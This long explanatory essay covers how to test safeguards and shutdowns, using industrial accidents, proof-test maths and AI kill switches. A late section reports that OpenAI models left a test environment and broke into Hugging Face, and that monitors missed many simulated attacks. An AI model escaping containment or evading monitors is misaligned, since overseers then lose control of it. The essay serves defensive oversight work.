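| Fault | The page servers discard replies from the delivery service |
| Exposure | 1% of visitors, or about 1,000 pages a minute, for ten minutes while the responsible engineers are present |
| Comparison | Another 1% of visitors, without the fault |
| Expected result | Pages appear within a second without a delivery date, each makes only one retry, and no more fail than in the comparison group |
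| Abort threshold | Ten failed pages in the exposed group within one minute |
| Other reasons to stop | Monitoring data stop arriving, or pages slow down for other visitors |
| Restoration | Engineers turn off the fault and confirm that delivery dates return and retries fall to their usual level |

At the normal failure rate, the exposed group has about two failed pages a minute. If failures are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in only about one minute in 21,500, so the threshold is unlikely to stop a sound experiment. If the contingency branch fails every time, the group reaches ten failures in under a second, and about 500 pages fail if the fault then takes 30 seconds to turn off. The shop should decide beforehand whether it can accept that many failures.

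The threshold can miss a smaller defect. If the branch fails on 0.3% of pages, the exposed group has about five failures a minute, and the experiment has only a 28% chance of stopping early. Comparing the two groups at the end is more sensitive, since the exposed group would have about 50 failures and the other about 20.

The stop control is also a contingency branch, so the engineers should first try it with the fault limited to staff accounts. They should also count how many pages the fault affected. If it affected all 10,000 pages and none failed because of the missing date, the 95% upper bound on the branch's failure rate is 0.03% under the conditions of those ten minutes.

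Limiting the exposure also limits what the shop can learn about load. Retries for 1% of visitors add only 1% to the delivery service's traffic, while retries for every visitor would double it. The shop could raise the exposure in steps, or give 1% of visitors a separate group of servers with 1% of the usual capacity and inject the fault for all of those visitors. The separate group would have a realistic ratio of load to capacity on production hardware, and an overload would stay within it as long as it shared no database or network bottleneck with the rest of the shop.

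## Setting the test interval for a standby safeguard

A safeguard that passes a test today can stop working next month, so someone has to decide how often to repeat the test. Industrial plants rely on proof tests, which are periodic checks meant to reveal hidden failures in standby equipment. Official investigations of several major accidents describe safeguards that had failed or were defective when they were needed, and what the tests had missed.

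### Deepwater Horizon: wiring faults in both control pods

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. The wellhead had a blowout preventer, a stack of devices for closing the well. One of them, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut the drillpipe and seal the well in a single operation. An automatic emergency system called the deadman should have closed this ram when the rig lost its power, communication and hydraulic connections to the preventer.

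Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could carry out the deadman sequence. In 2014, the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported that both pods had wiring faults.

Missing or disconnected wires in the blue pod probably gave a false indication that power and communications from the rig had failed. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while monitoring the hydraulic pressure, and the battery went flat before the accident.

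In the yellow pod, the fault was in the valve that starts the ram's high-pressure closure. The valve has two electric coils so that one can open it if the other fails. Someone had wired them incorrectly, so they produced opposing magnetic fields. In bench tests, the valve always opened when only one coil had power, but when both did, it stayed shut in all but one test.

The CSB concludes that the yellow pod probably worked anyway, because one latent defect cancelled another. A 9-volt battery that powered one of the coils was probably too weak in the cold water, so the other coil opened the valve unopposed. The ram still failed to seal the well, because the drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades. Earlier investigations gave other accounts of when the ram closed, and the CSB does not rule all of them out.

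Several tests could have exposed the wiring faults, but the required ones did not reach them.

| Test | Status before the accident | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the ram at low pressure | Required every week | Nothing about the faulty valve, which controls only high-pressure closure |
| Closing the ram at high pressure | Not required | A yellow-pod valve that stays shut |
| Running the deadman sequence as a whole | Not required | A failure only if neither pod works |
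| Powering both coils after rebuilding a valve | In the written procedures of the manufacturer and the rig's owner, but the CSB found no record that anyone did it | Coils that oppose each other |
| Running the deadman from each electronic module separately | In the manufacturer's factory procedure | The wiring faults in both pods |

US regulators began requiring deadman tests after the accident. The CSB objected that a preventer with the same defects could still pass, because the new industry standard let a crew test the system as a whole. If the blue pod's battery was fresh on the day of the test, or if only one pod worked, the crew would see the ram close and have no sign of a defect.

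### Buncefield and Bhopal

On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, and its three alarms could not sound because the displayed level stayed below their thresholds. A separate high-level switch should then have closed the incoming pipelines, but it failed to operate. Petrol began to overflow by 5:37, and the vapour exploded soon after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

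*Buncefield*, the account by the regulators in the COMAH Competent Authority, found that the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. Nobody established the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck.

The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. The horizontal position was for normal operation, and the lowest position disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff apparently thought it was meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After the periodic tests, they left the lever in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

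The test could not detect whether the switch had been disabled since the previous test, because raising the lever would set off the alarm either way. The records could therefore show no failures for a switch that was disabled most of the time.

According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the tank's original switch, from the early 1980s, could not be checked. The newer switch had a lever that allowed testing, but the lever could also disable the switch. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warned other sites to lock the lever in place after every test.

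At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, staff had knowingly taken safeguards out of service before the gas release of December 1984. According to the timetable in Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), which is based on the company's own report, the plant shut down the refrigeration for its tanks of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, in June. Staff also disconnected the temperature alarm, and in October they put the scrubber, which neutralised escaping gas, on standby. The flare tower, which burned off gas, was down for maintenance, for about three months according to HSE's *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) adds that the emergency water curtain was too small for such a release, and puts immediate deaths at close to 3,800. The plant's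 managers would have learned little from more frequent proof tests, since they could already have known that most of these safeguards were off.

### The average for one tested device

The test interval matters most for failures that start at an unknown moment and stay hidden until the next test. Let λ be the rate of such failures per year and T the number of years between tests. Suppose λ is constant, each test finds every hidden failure, and a repair leaves the device as good as new.

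At time t after a test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one. A demand can come at any time in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is about half the final value:

average = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

If a safeguard has a failure rate λ of 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years of service, and is tested every T years, it is unavailable for an average of about λT/2 of the time. This fraction is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.05 with tests every five years. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which the approximation overstates slightly at long intervals.

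| Time between tests | λT/2 | Exact average | Chance that the device is dead just before a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
| 1 year | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 5 years | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 20 years | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

If a demand comes once in ten years, an installation tested yearly would have an unprotected demand about once in 1,000 years, and one tested every five years about once in 200. A company with 100 such installations would expect an unprotected demand about every ten years with yearly tests, or every two years if it tested every five.

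The formula can also give the longest test interval that meets a reliability target. A Norwegian guideline described by the CSB requires a blowout preventer to fail in fewer than one of 100 activations to seal around drillpipe or close an open hole. For a device with λ = 0.02 per year, T can be at most 2 × 0.01/0.02, or one year. If the true rate is 0.05 per year, the limit falls to about five months.

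The average chance of failure is only valid for demands that arrive independently of the tests. If a storm kept the test crew away and also caused the emergency, the device would be needed near the end of its test interval, when its chance of failure is twice the average.

### Two devices and the failures they share

Suppose a second device of the same kind can do the job alone, and staff test both on the same day each year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both have failed at time t is about (λt)². The average over the interval is (λT)²/3, or 0.02²/3 = 0.00013.

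Squaring the single-device average would give 0.0001, which is too low because both devices' chances of being dead peak at the same time, just before the tests.

Now suppose that 10% of each device's failures have a cause that disables both. Engineers usually write this fraction as β. The shared failures behave like those of a single device with a rate of βλ, so they contribute βλT/2. The rest must still occur separately in both devices:

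average = βλT/2 + ((1 − β)λT)²/3 = 0.0010 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

The result is about eight times the figure for independent failures, and the shared part accounts for 90% of it. The shared part is so large because a single event during the year can cause a shared failure, with a chance proportional to λT, while separate failures require two events, with a chance proportional to the square of λT, which is only 0.0004 when λT is 0.02. At these values, the shared part is larger once β exceeds about 1.3%.

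| Arrangement, tested yearly | If failures are independent | If 10% are shared by all devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One device | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two devices | 0.00013 | 0.0011 |
| Three devices | 0.000002 | 0.0010 |

A third device therefore adds almost nothing. The money would usually be better spent on reducing β, for example by buying the second device from another manufacturer, giving it a separate power supply, or having a different team maintain it.

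Testing the two devices six months apart also helps. If staff check the second device as soon as they find that the first has failed, a shared failure stays hidden for at most six months, and its contribution falls to 0.0005. Separate failures contribute about 0.00007, so the total is roughly half of what it was. Staggering the tests also makes a technician less likely to repeat the same mistake on both devices.

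The 10% in this example is an assumption, and a team can easily underestimate β by counting only physical causes. At Buncefield, the gauge and the switch worked on different principles, but one contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch. The COMAH Competent Authority also found that managers did not consider the weaknesses of the two devices together. The unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, which was frequently disabled.

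Nobody established how the wires came loose in Deepwater Horizon's blue pod, so the two pods' faults may have had separate origins. But both pods certainly lacked a test that would have found their faults.

Testing two devices only as a pair also loses much of the benefit of having two. Suppose a crew runs the deadman once a year for ten years and the ram closes every time. If the pods fail independently, each with λ = 0.02, there is a 31% chance that only one still works. The pair's average probability of failure on demand over the next year is then about 0.003, more than 20 times what it would be if the crew tested each pod separately.

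### What λT/2 leaves out

Frequent tests find hidden failures sooner, but each test can also take the safeguard out of service. If the plant keeps running while the device is offline for τ years during each test, this adds τ/T to the average unavailability. With λ = 0.02 per year and eight hours per test, the sum λT/2 + τ/T is lowest at T = √(2τ/λ), or about three and a half months. Weekly tests would make the sum almost eight times as high as this minimum, because the device would spend nearly 5% of its time under test.

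Tests can also damage equipment. Cutting drillpipe can damage the blind shear ram, so companies do not regularly test whether the ram can cut it. The CSB acknowledged that repeated high-pressure closures might cause excessive wear, but it thought that subsea tests from each pod at a suitable frequency could ensure that the function was reliable.

A test can mask the fault it is meant to reveal. When investigators ran the yellow pod's deadman sequence three times after the accident, the ram closed each time, but late on the first run. The CSB explains that the weak battery died during that run, which allowed the valve to open. A tester who ignored the delay would have recorded three successes.

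Another risk is that staff leave the device disabled after a test, as they did at Buncefield. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the emergency feedwater pumps started, but closed valves on both lines kept water from the steam generators for about eight minutes. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and probably never reopened them. A single test could disable both lines, even though each was meant to back up the other.

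If staff leave a device disabled after a fraction h of tests, and the next test corrects this, the mistake adds h to the device's average unavailability regardless of the test interval. Having a second person check the valve or lever after each test reduces this contribution, but testing more often does not. At Buncefield, the assumption that the next test would correct the mistake was wrong.

Time that a plant runs with a known, unrepaired failure also counts toward a safeguard's unavailability. By early April 2004, people at Buncefield knew that an earlier high-level switch on Tank 912 had failed, but the tank stayed in use and didn't get a new switch until 1 July. Tank 911, which was very busy, had operated without one for at least nine months. If a safeguard is missing for nine months, its unavailability for that year is at least 0.75, compared with the 0.01 that the formula gives for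 yearly tests.

A design fault present from the first day needs separate treatment. The control room screens at Buncefield had a red emergency stop button that should have closed the valves at the side of the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. One press would have revealed this, and after a repair there would have been no reason to expect the same failure again. The blind shear ram's inability to cut off-centre pipe was harder to find. Crews tested the ram with no pipe in the way, so it could have passed every month for decades.

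The table combines these effects for one device with λ = 0.02. The other values are invented to show how the balance can shift.

| Contribution | Monthly tests | Yearly tests | Five-yearly tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden failures | 0.0008 | 0.0099 | 0.0484 |
| Eight hours offline for each test | 0.0110 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| Left disabled after 1% of tests | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| One month's wait for each repair | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 |
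| Design cannot meet 2% of demands | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Total | 0.0435 | 0.0425 | 0.0802 |

Testing yearly instead of every five years nearly halves the total, but testing monthly instead of yearly slightly increases it. Once tests are yearly, the company would gain more by improving the design or the last step of the test procedure than by testing more often.

These figures also assume that λ stays the same as the device ages. Seals harden and metal corrodes, so λ may rise. If it triples after 15 years, yearly tests will give a hidden-failure contribution of 0.03 instead of 0.01. Batteries fail more predictably. A battery that always lasts two years and is next checked after five will be dead for 60% of the interval. It is better to replace it every year than to calculate an average.

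The calculation covers only the device, but many safeguards also need a person to start them. The CSB notes that once the crew's response is included, it is difficult to expect a blowout preventer to fail less than once in 100 activations.

### Estimating the rate of hidden failures

The best source for λ is test records from similar devices in similar service. If a company tests 200 valves every year for five years and finds 20 failures, the rate is 20 per 1,000 device-years, or 0.02 per year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031, so the test interval that meets a given target could differ by a factor of two and a half.

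Even with no failures, the rule of three requires 150 device-years to support a claim that the failure rate λ is below 0.02 per year, which is more than a single safeguard can ever provide. A plant with one valve therefore has to use data from other plants, and check whether their valves handle the same fluid at the same temperature and get the same maintenance.

Accident reports provide little of the data needed to estimate a failure rate, since they describe devices that failed and seldom count the ones that passed. They do show how unreliable the records can be. The Buncefield gauge failed 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 a year, but none of these failures were in the depot's electronic defect log. An engineer who used that log would have estimated a rate near zero. The gauge was in daily use, so people noticed when it stuck. They would not notice a stuck standby device between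 tests, and a technician who frees a sticking valve before testing it will record a pass.

Test conditions also affect the estimated failure rate. Without a load, the blowout preventer's batteries kept a normal voltage until they were almost dead. Investigators did not discover that one 9-volt battery in the yellow pod had failed until they tested it under a realistic load. Before the accident, the manufacturer's tests had shown that the batteries could complete fewer deadman sequences in the cold. A failure rate estimated from no-load tests in a warm workshop would have been far too low for the seabed.

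A few successful demands are also not enough to establish that a safeguard is reliable. In June 2003, the Deepwater Horizon's ram cut a 6⅝-inch drillpipe, which was larger than the manufacturer later advised it could reliably shear. The rig used pipe of that size for most of the drilling at Macondo. One success in one attempt is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 95%.

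### Applying the formula to software

A restore script can stop working when its dependencies change, even though its code does not wear out. If these changes occur at irregular times and a full test reveals the resulting faults, λT/2 is as reasonable an estimate of average unavailability for the script as for a valve. A test that runs only part of the restore cannot detect faults in the rest.

In the database move, the company last tested its restore 14 months ago. Suppose that some change breaks it on average 0.3 times a year. The chance that it is broken today is 1 − e^(−0.3 × 14/12), or about 30%, which is the figure used earlier to rank the branch. The company needs a restore 0.2 times a year and loses $500,000 if it fails. If a rehearsal costs $1,000, the choice of interval looks like this:

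| Time between rehearsals | Average chance that the restore is broken | Expected loss per year | Rehearsals per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2% | $1,200 | $12,000 | $13,200 |
| 3 months | 3.7% | $3,700 | $4,000 | $7,700 |
| 1 year | 14% | $13,600 | $1,000 | $14,600 |
| 5 years | 48% | $48,200 | $200 | $48,400 |

The cheapest interval is about √(2c/(DLλ)), where c is the cost of a rehearsal, D is the number of demands per year and L is the loss. Here it is 0.26 years, or about three months. Because of the square root, errors in the estimates have a fairly small effect on the interval. If the restore breaks four times as often as the company thinks, the best interval is half as long.

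Unlike the owner of a valve on the seabed, the owner of software often knows when something has changed. If 80% of breakages come from the company's own upgrades, a rehearsal after each upgrade would catch them at once. Scheduled tests would then be needed only for the remaining 20%, which occur at a rate of 0.06 a year. Expiry dates are even easier to handle. A password that expires after 90 days and is renewed only at a yearly test is invalid for three quarters of the year, but renewing it automatically in the second month avoids the problem.

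The formula does not apply to a bug that has been in the code from the start. The check_copy function, for example, crashes when only the original table is empty, and it is no more likely to have that defect a year after it was written. Rehearsals with data in both tables will pass every time, whether monthly or every five years. If only the original table is empty in 2% of demands, the bug adds 0.02 to the probability of failure on demand, whatever the test interval. One test of that case would expose the bug, and a correct repair would remove it, at least until someone changes the code again.

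Software bugs also limit what redundancy can achieve, because two servers running the same program have the same bugs. For failures caused by these bugs, β is 100%. Google ran separate copies of Service Control in every region, and a policy with a blank field crashed them all. Another copy would have protected the service against a broken machine, but it would have crashed on the same policy.

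## Testing a shutdown without causing the harm it prevents

A full test of an emergency shutdown usually means stopping the system it protects, whereas a company can rehearse a database restore on a spare server without disturbing anyone. A chemical plant tested this way loses production and may take days to restart. The sudden stop can damage hot equipment, and the test can even create the danger the shutdown is meant to prevent.

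For the earlier safeguard with λ = 0.02 a year and one demand every ten years, testing yearly instead of every five years prevents 0.1 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.004 accidents a year and requires 0.8 extra tests a year. If each test has more than a 0.004/0.8 = 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad accident, the extra tests do more harm than good.

### A safety test at Chernobyl

On 25 April 1986, before a routine shutdown, the crew of reactor 4 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine began preparing a safety test. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the test was meant to measure how long the turbines would keep spinning and powering the main cooling pumps after the station lost its main electricity supply. In a test the year before, the power had run down too quickly, so engineers wanted to try new voltage regulators.

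According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the crew planned to lower the reactor's power, isolate the emergency coolant system so that it would not start by mistake, and then trip the turbine. Four of the eight main pumps would have a separate power supply and keep running as the turbine slowed.

The crew could have shut down the reactor first and measured the electricity from the coasting turbine. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, explains that the plan kept the reactor running so the crew could repeat the test if necessary. Managers had sent the plan to the regulator in January and took the lack of a reply as approval.

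IChemE also writes that staff disabled most of the emergency shutdown systems. A more detailed review by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), examined three protections that an earlier report had listed as disabled:

| Protection | What staff did | Effect on the accident, according to the IAEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency core cooling | Blocked it for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's approval | None |
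| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it, as normal procedures required at low power | Without the block, the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Shutdown when the water level in the steam drums is low | Did not reset it as the rules required, but protection at a lower water level still worked | None |

The plan called for 700 megawatts of thermal power. Early on 26 April the power fell to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear, and the crew could not restore it to the planned level. They changed the procedure on the spot and began the test at 200 megawatts. By then they had withdrawn almost all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the chain reaction.

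The emergency shutdown inserted these rods, and it had a latent defect. Each rod had a graphite section below the absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of its channel, which briefly increased the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers had discovered the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, and the chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Apparently many people believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

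The IAEA thinks that inserting the rods was probably decisive in the explosion, though what started the power surge is uncertain. It thinks the test also contributed, because as the pumps slowed, they delivered less coolant and more of the water turned to steam, which speeds up the reaction in this type of reactor. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that the flow fell by only 10% in 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator kept the power from rising. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in defending the test, but the IAEA also accepts that a pump failure or a broken fuel channel could have set off a similar accident.

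The crew's preparation for the turbine measurement is therefore easier to fault than the measurement itself. They brought the reactor into a state that no procedure covered and no independent body had analysed, and in which the emergency shutdown was dangerous. The IAEA concluded that staff should stop a test when its procedure does not work as planned, and evaluate any changes through a process prepared in advance. At Chernobyl, the crew needed to stop before withdrawing most of the control rods, because after that the usual way of abandoning the test was no longer safe.

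### Testing part of a shutdown

Engineers can often check most of a shutdown system without stopping the plant. For example, a valve should close a gas line when the pressure gets too high. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares it with a set limit, and an actuator moves the valve.

| Method | What staff do | Faults it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial stroke | Move the valve about 15% of the way and return it | The valve sticks later in its travel, closes too slowly or leaks when shut |
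| Separate tests of each part | Apply a known pressure to the sensor, send the computer a test signal and command the actuator directly | A broken connection between the parts, or a total response time that is too long |
| Bypass of one channel | Disconnect one of several redundant sensors and test it while the others stay in service | A fault in the computer or valve, or a condition that disables all the sensors together |
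| Simulation | Connect the computer to a model of the plant | Anything the model leaves out, including faults in the real valve |
| Full test during a planned stop | Close the valve completely while the line is out of use | Faults that appear only at working pressure, temperature or flow |

The weekly low-pressure closure of the Deepwater Horizon's ram, which did not use the miswired valve, was also a partial test.

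Separate tests are more reliable if they overlap. Suppose the sensor reports pressure in bar and the computer expects pounds per square inch. Each can pass its own test in its own unit, but together they would not close the valve at the intended pressure. A technician can find this mistake by applying pressure to the sensor and reading the result at the computer. The next test should run from the computer to the valve, so that both tests include the computer.

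Bypassing a channel temporarily weakens the protection. Suppose the plant has three independent sensors, each with a 1% chance of having failed, and the computer closes the valve when at least two report high pressure. The chance that too few sensors work when the valve is needed is about 0.03%. If staff disconnect one sensor and the computer still needs two reports, both remaining sensors have to work, and the chance of failure rises to about 2%. Six hours of testing a month therefore raises the average chance of failure by more than half, to about 0.046%. Staff can instead set the disconnected channel to report high pressure. Either remaining sensor can then close the valve, which makes the protection stronger during the test, but a single false high reading will stop the plant.

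Simulation is usually the only safe way to examine a shutdown from a dangerous state. After Chernobyl, some analysts found that their models could not easily reproduce the published power surge. They looked for a missing mechanism and proposed the effect of the control rods, which Soviet experts acknowledged in 1987. Before the accident, a model without that effect would have made the shutdown look safe.

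A plant that has to stop anyway can use its emergency shutdown to do so. This tests the whole shutdown chain at working pressure with little extra lost production, although the sudden stop strains the equipment more than a gradual one.

### The value of a partial test

The basic formula λT/2 extends to a mixture of partial and full tests. Let f be the fraction of hidden failures that the partial test can find, T₁ the time between partial tests and T₂ the time between full tests. Failures that the partial test can find occur at a rate of fλ and stay hidden for T₁/2 on average. The others occur at a rate of (1 − f)λ and stay hidden until the next full test, for T₂/2 on average. When the probabilities are small, they add up:

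average ≈ fλT₁/2 + (1 − f)λT₂/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, monthly partial tests that find 60% of failures, and a full test every five years, the average is

0.6 × 0.02 × (1/12)/2 + 0.4 × 0.02 × 5/2 = 0.0005 + 0.02 = 0.0205

Without the partial tests it would be 0.05. Almost all of the remaining 0.0205 comes from failures that the partial test cannot find, so running that test more often hardly helps.

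| Test plan | Average probability of failure on demand |
| --- | --- |
| Full test every five years, no partial tests | 0.0500 |
| The same, plus monthly partial tests that find 60% | 0.0205 |
| Weekly partial tests instead of monthly | 0.0201 |
| Monthly partial tests that find 90% | 0.0058 |
| Monthly partial tests that find 60%, full test every two years | 0.0085 |
| Monthly partial tests that find only 30% | 0.0353 |

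The average probability of failure depends heavily on f, the fraction of failures that partial tests detect, which a team can estimate from its records. If partial tests found 12 failures and full tests found eight that they had missed, the estimate of f is 12/20, or 60%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from 36% to 81%, so the average probability of failure could be from about 0.010 to 0.032.

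The full test may also miss some failures. If these are 5% of the total and the device stays in service for 20 years without a demand, they alone contribute 0.05 × 0.02 × 20/2 = 0.01.

Partial tests also lengthen the best interval between full tests. That interval is proportional to 1/√λ, and only the failures that the partial test misses now count, so λ becomes (1 − f)λ. With f = 60%, the best interval is 1/√0.4, or about 1.6, times as long, so a plant can run its most dangerous tests less often.

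### Stopping AI services and agents

A company can stop an AI agent by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. It can also halt the jobs the agent has started, or withdraw the underlying model from every user. Each action can fail separately. A large deletion may keep running on a database server after the agent that started it loses its credentials, and a halted job may start again because the scheduler treats the halt as a crash and retries the job.

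Some products let staff choose how much to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. The smaller actions are suitable for frequent partial tests:

| Partial test | What staff should check | What it can miss |
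| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke the credentials of one test agent | Every tool refuses its requests, and how long that takes | Systems that this agent never uses |
| Halt one job on a test server | The job and everything it started have stopped, and nothing restarts them | Jobs that run on another team's systems |
| Withdraw a model from staff accounts | Requests fail with a clear error or move to another model | The extra load when all customers move at once |

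The missing load can be large. If the withdrawn model handled 40% of a company's requests, its other models would have to handle 1.67 times their usual number.

A company can run a full withdrawal test when it retires a model. Suppose changes to the company's systems break the withdrawal procedure 0.5 times a year, a monthly test on staff accounts finds 60% of these faults, and the company retires a model every 18 months. The chance that the procedure is broken at a random moment is about 15%, compared with about 30% without the monthly tests. These figures come from the exact formula because λT₂ is no longer small.

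Even a stop that works can do damage if it interrupts a task. Suppose the database move takes the agent two hours, including six minutes when it switches customers from the old server to the new one. If someone stops the agent during the switch, some new records may exist only on the old server and others only on the new one. A stop at a random moment has a 5% chance of landing in those six minutes, so ten random tests have a 60% chance of missing the problem. One test that deliberately stops the agent during the switch is enough to show it.

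The company can reduce this risk by staging the shutdown. The harness first refuses new tasks, then lets the agent reach a point where the data are consistent, and finally revokes its credentials. A separate program or an engineer needs credentials to finish or undo the move, since the agent no longer has any. If the agent is doing serious harm, staff have to skip the waiting period and accept the interrupted work, so they should test both the staged and the immediate shutdown.

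### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US government order forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two new models at short notice. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

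Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that less capable models could produce the same results, but complied.

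On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July with a new safety filter, and its return to cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft was due to follow. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an outside account, also describes a suspension of about three weeks under a US Department of Commerce order.

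Anthropic could withdraw two models while keeping its others available, but it could not carry out the narrower action the government had ordered because it lacked a reliable record of each user's nationality. A test that only switched a model off would not have revealed that gap.

The episode is weaker evidence about speed and side effects. In its two statements, Anthropic did not say when the last user lost access or what happened to running tasks. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built important systems around it. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably cause more disruption.

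### Automatic shutdown and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that OpenAI has since changed its response system and aims to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement in hindsight, about an incident it had already studied.

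An automatic shutdown can act when nobody answers the page, but its false alarms also take effect without review. If a monitor checks 10,000 database moves a day and wrongly stops 0.1% of them, it interrupts ten moves a day. With the six-minute switch described above, one of these stops would leave a database in an inconsistent state about every two days.

OpenAI could test such a system in parts. The monitor can first record which agents it would have stopped, which lets staff measure the rate of false alarms. Staff can separately send the stop command to a test agent. They also need to test the two together, by planting a harmless action that should trigger the monitor and checking that the agent stops.

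The monitor may be the weakest part. Axios describes a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in which monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time. Even a stop command that always works cannot help if the monitor misses the attack. The test involved an older model and attacks designed for the test, so it does not show how often monitoring misses attacks in ordinary use.

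US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that on 16 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate Senate bill. That bill would let the companies decide whether to use the switch.

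A 13 July draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these operators to be able to stop a model from running, end access for all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. After a serious incident, it could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for violations.

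The draft does not require anyone to test the shutdown. The department would verify compliance after giving an order, so a latent defect might first appear during the emergency. Under another clause, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies that test and repair their shutdown, but gives other companies little reason to look for defects.

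Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects more broadly in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop there, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". His objection would be especially strong if a company could comply by having a switch it had never used. When the department writes the detailed rules, it could reduce this problem by requiring regular partial tests and a full test when each model is retired.

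Customers can act without waiting for the law. TechTarget, a technology publisher, advises companies to consider AI intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts. Such a contract could also require the vendor to disclose the date and scope of its last withdrawal test, and to let the customer try its own fallback during the next one.

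## Drilling people for procedures they seldom use

In the database move, the third approved branch depends on an engineer answering a page, working out what the agent has left half finished and deciding what to do next. The company can test the pager, the login and the stop command without learning whether she can still do this. Her skill can fade between emergencies without anyone noticing, much as a restore script can break.

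### How quickly skills fade

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill through disuse. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) collected 189 measurements from 53 articles and used 178 of them to estimate the loss after different intervals. In a typical study, people trained to a set standard, took a test, stopped practising and took the test again later. The effect size, d, is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. A negative d means that people got worse.

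The last column of the table converts d into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both tests.

| Time without practice | Measurements | Effect size (d) | Newly trained people who would outperform the average retested person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
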